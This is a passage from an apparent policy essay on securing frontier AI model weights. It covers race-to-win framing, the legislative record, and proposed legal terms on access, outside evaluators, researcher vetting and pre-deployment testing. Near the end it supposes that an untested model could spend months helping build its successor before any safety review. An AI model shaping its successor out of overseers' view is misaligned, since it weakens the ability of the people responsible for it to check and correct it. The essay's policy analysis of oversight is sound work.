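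Officials who present security as a way to win face pressure to choose the second course, because a pause appears to help the rival. When Semafor asked about the June controls, a Commerce Department spokesman stressed how fast the government had worked to ensure that "America remains the global leader in AI". That is a natural answer to companies complaining about lost time, but it also implies that lost time is the main drawback of a safety review.

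Loudly presenting weight security as a way to win could also lead more people to try to steal the weights. Werner (2024) argued in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that if Chinese leaders believe American companies' claim that whoever leads in AI will dominate permanently, they have every reason to catch up by any available means, including stealing weights.

People who talk about winning at AI can later change their position. Werner criticised Sam Altman for a 2024 article that described AI as a contest between the United States and its rivals and called for massive investment in infrastructure. By November 2026, Altman was proposing shared limits on superintelligence. But a data centre built or a law passed to win the contest may not serve shared limits, and officials who inherit it may still prefer to use it to win.

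### Does talk of winning get results?

The main defence of this language is that it works. Werner considered it dangerous but called it essentially the only effective way to win support from both American parties for public spending on AI. She also thought securing weights was the most important step in keeping the US lead. A supporter of SL5 could reasonably conclude that a secure data centre built for the wrong reason is better than none.

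The record of actual measures supports a weaker version of this claim.

| Measure | Main reason given | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Preventing catastrophic harm | Passed by the legislature, then vetoed |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois (2025–26) | Preventing catastrophic harm | Passed by large majorities; no required security level |
| AI security sections of the defence act (2025) | Protecting military systems and advanced AI from hostile states | Became law; guidance and rules for contractors |
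| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Stopping dangerous models | Sponsors from both parties; little progress by September |
| Order of 12 June (2026) | National security | Imposed without a vote; withdrawn after 18 days |

Appeals to safety have won votes in state legislatures, so rivalry is not the only argument that works. But the state laws cost companies fairly little and commit almost no public money to securing weights. In Congress, the national-security measures became law while the bill about dangerous models stalled. SL5 would cost tens of billions of dollars, and anyone who wants the government to help pay for it will probably need the national-security camp's support.

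The comparison exaggerates how much the language matters. Congress passes a defence act every year, and sponsors attach many smaller proposals to it because it is very likely to become law. The AI sections might have passed with a different justification, or failed as a separate bill. They also require much less than SL5, so they provide little evidence that talk of winning can get a very large budget approved.

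The June order also shows that invoking national security doesn't guarantee support, since members of Congress who want to protect American AI can still object to how an official goes about it. Two Republicans and two Democrats jointly asked for the order's legal and technical basis. At Kessler's hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

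### Terms that would keep the other camps

Supporters of a security law can accept the national-security camp's votes without adopting all of its priorities if they write limits into the text. The most useful limit would separate copying weights from using a model. The law could tightly control who may copy, move or change the weights, and leave decisions about customers to a different law with its own tests. Officials then could not use a power meant to stop theft to switch off a product.

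If the government restricts access, it should publish the criteria, give the developer a chance to respond, and let the restriction expire unless officials renew it and explain why. RUSI suggests borrowing familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, and only for a limited time. It expects formal standards to take too long, so it proposes agreeing first on basic disclosure and on what triggers a review. Some evidence would have to stay classified, but a congressional committee could see it in private.

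Outside evaluators need a protected right to see the evidence. Anthropic let METR into the company voluntarily and kept control over what METR could publish. A law could still let companies redact public reports but require them to show the full version to a designated public body. Illinois will let auditors read unredacted safety frameworks, though not necessarily the research data behind them. According to PulseAugur's summary, METR has made a similar proposal, in which companies would share sensitive information with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

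The national-security camp can fairly object that every evaluator is another possible leak. Evaluators can reduce that risk, as METR (2026) does by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and, for the most sensitive work, using codenames and telling only the researchers directly involved. But a small non-profit is still easier for a foreign intelligence service to penetrate than a government agency, so evaluators who hold secrets about methods may need security requirements of their own.

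Foreign researchers need protection from blanket bans. It would be better to vet people according to what their job gives them access to, with the strictest checks for the few who can enter a weight enclave. Nationality could be one factor in those checks. At Los Alamos, a ban on foreigners would have stopped Klaus Fuchs, but not Theodore Hall, an American-born physicist who also gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction after two weeks, even though its legal argument applied best to those who handled the weights.

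The hardest term to write is a commitment on how the lead will be used. White's letter cites the speed limit Amodei has proposed for self-improving AI. A simpler condition would require any company receiving public help with SL5 to finish specified safety tests before giving a new model to most of its staff. Testing only before public release would be too late, because the model might already have spent months helping to build its successor. Companies would resist the delay, and a government that had paid for the building in order to win might not enforce it. But compliance would be fairly easy to check. METR's assessment already used the dates when models became available to most Anthropic employees, and an evaluator could compare those dates with the test results without learning how the company trains its models.
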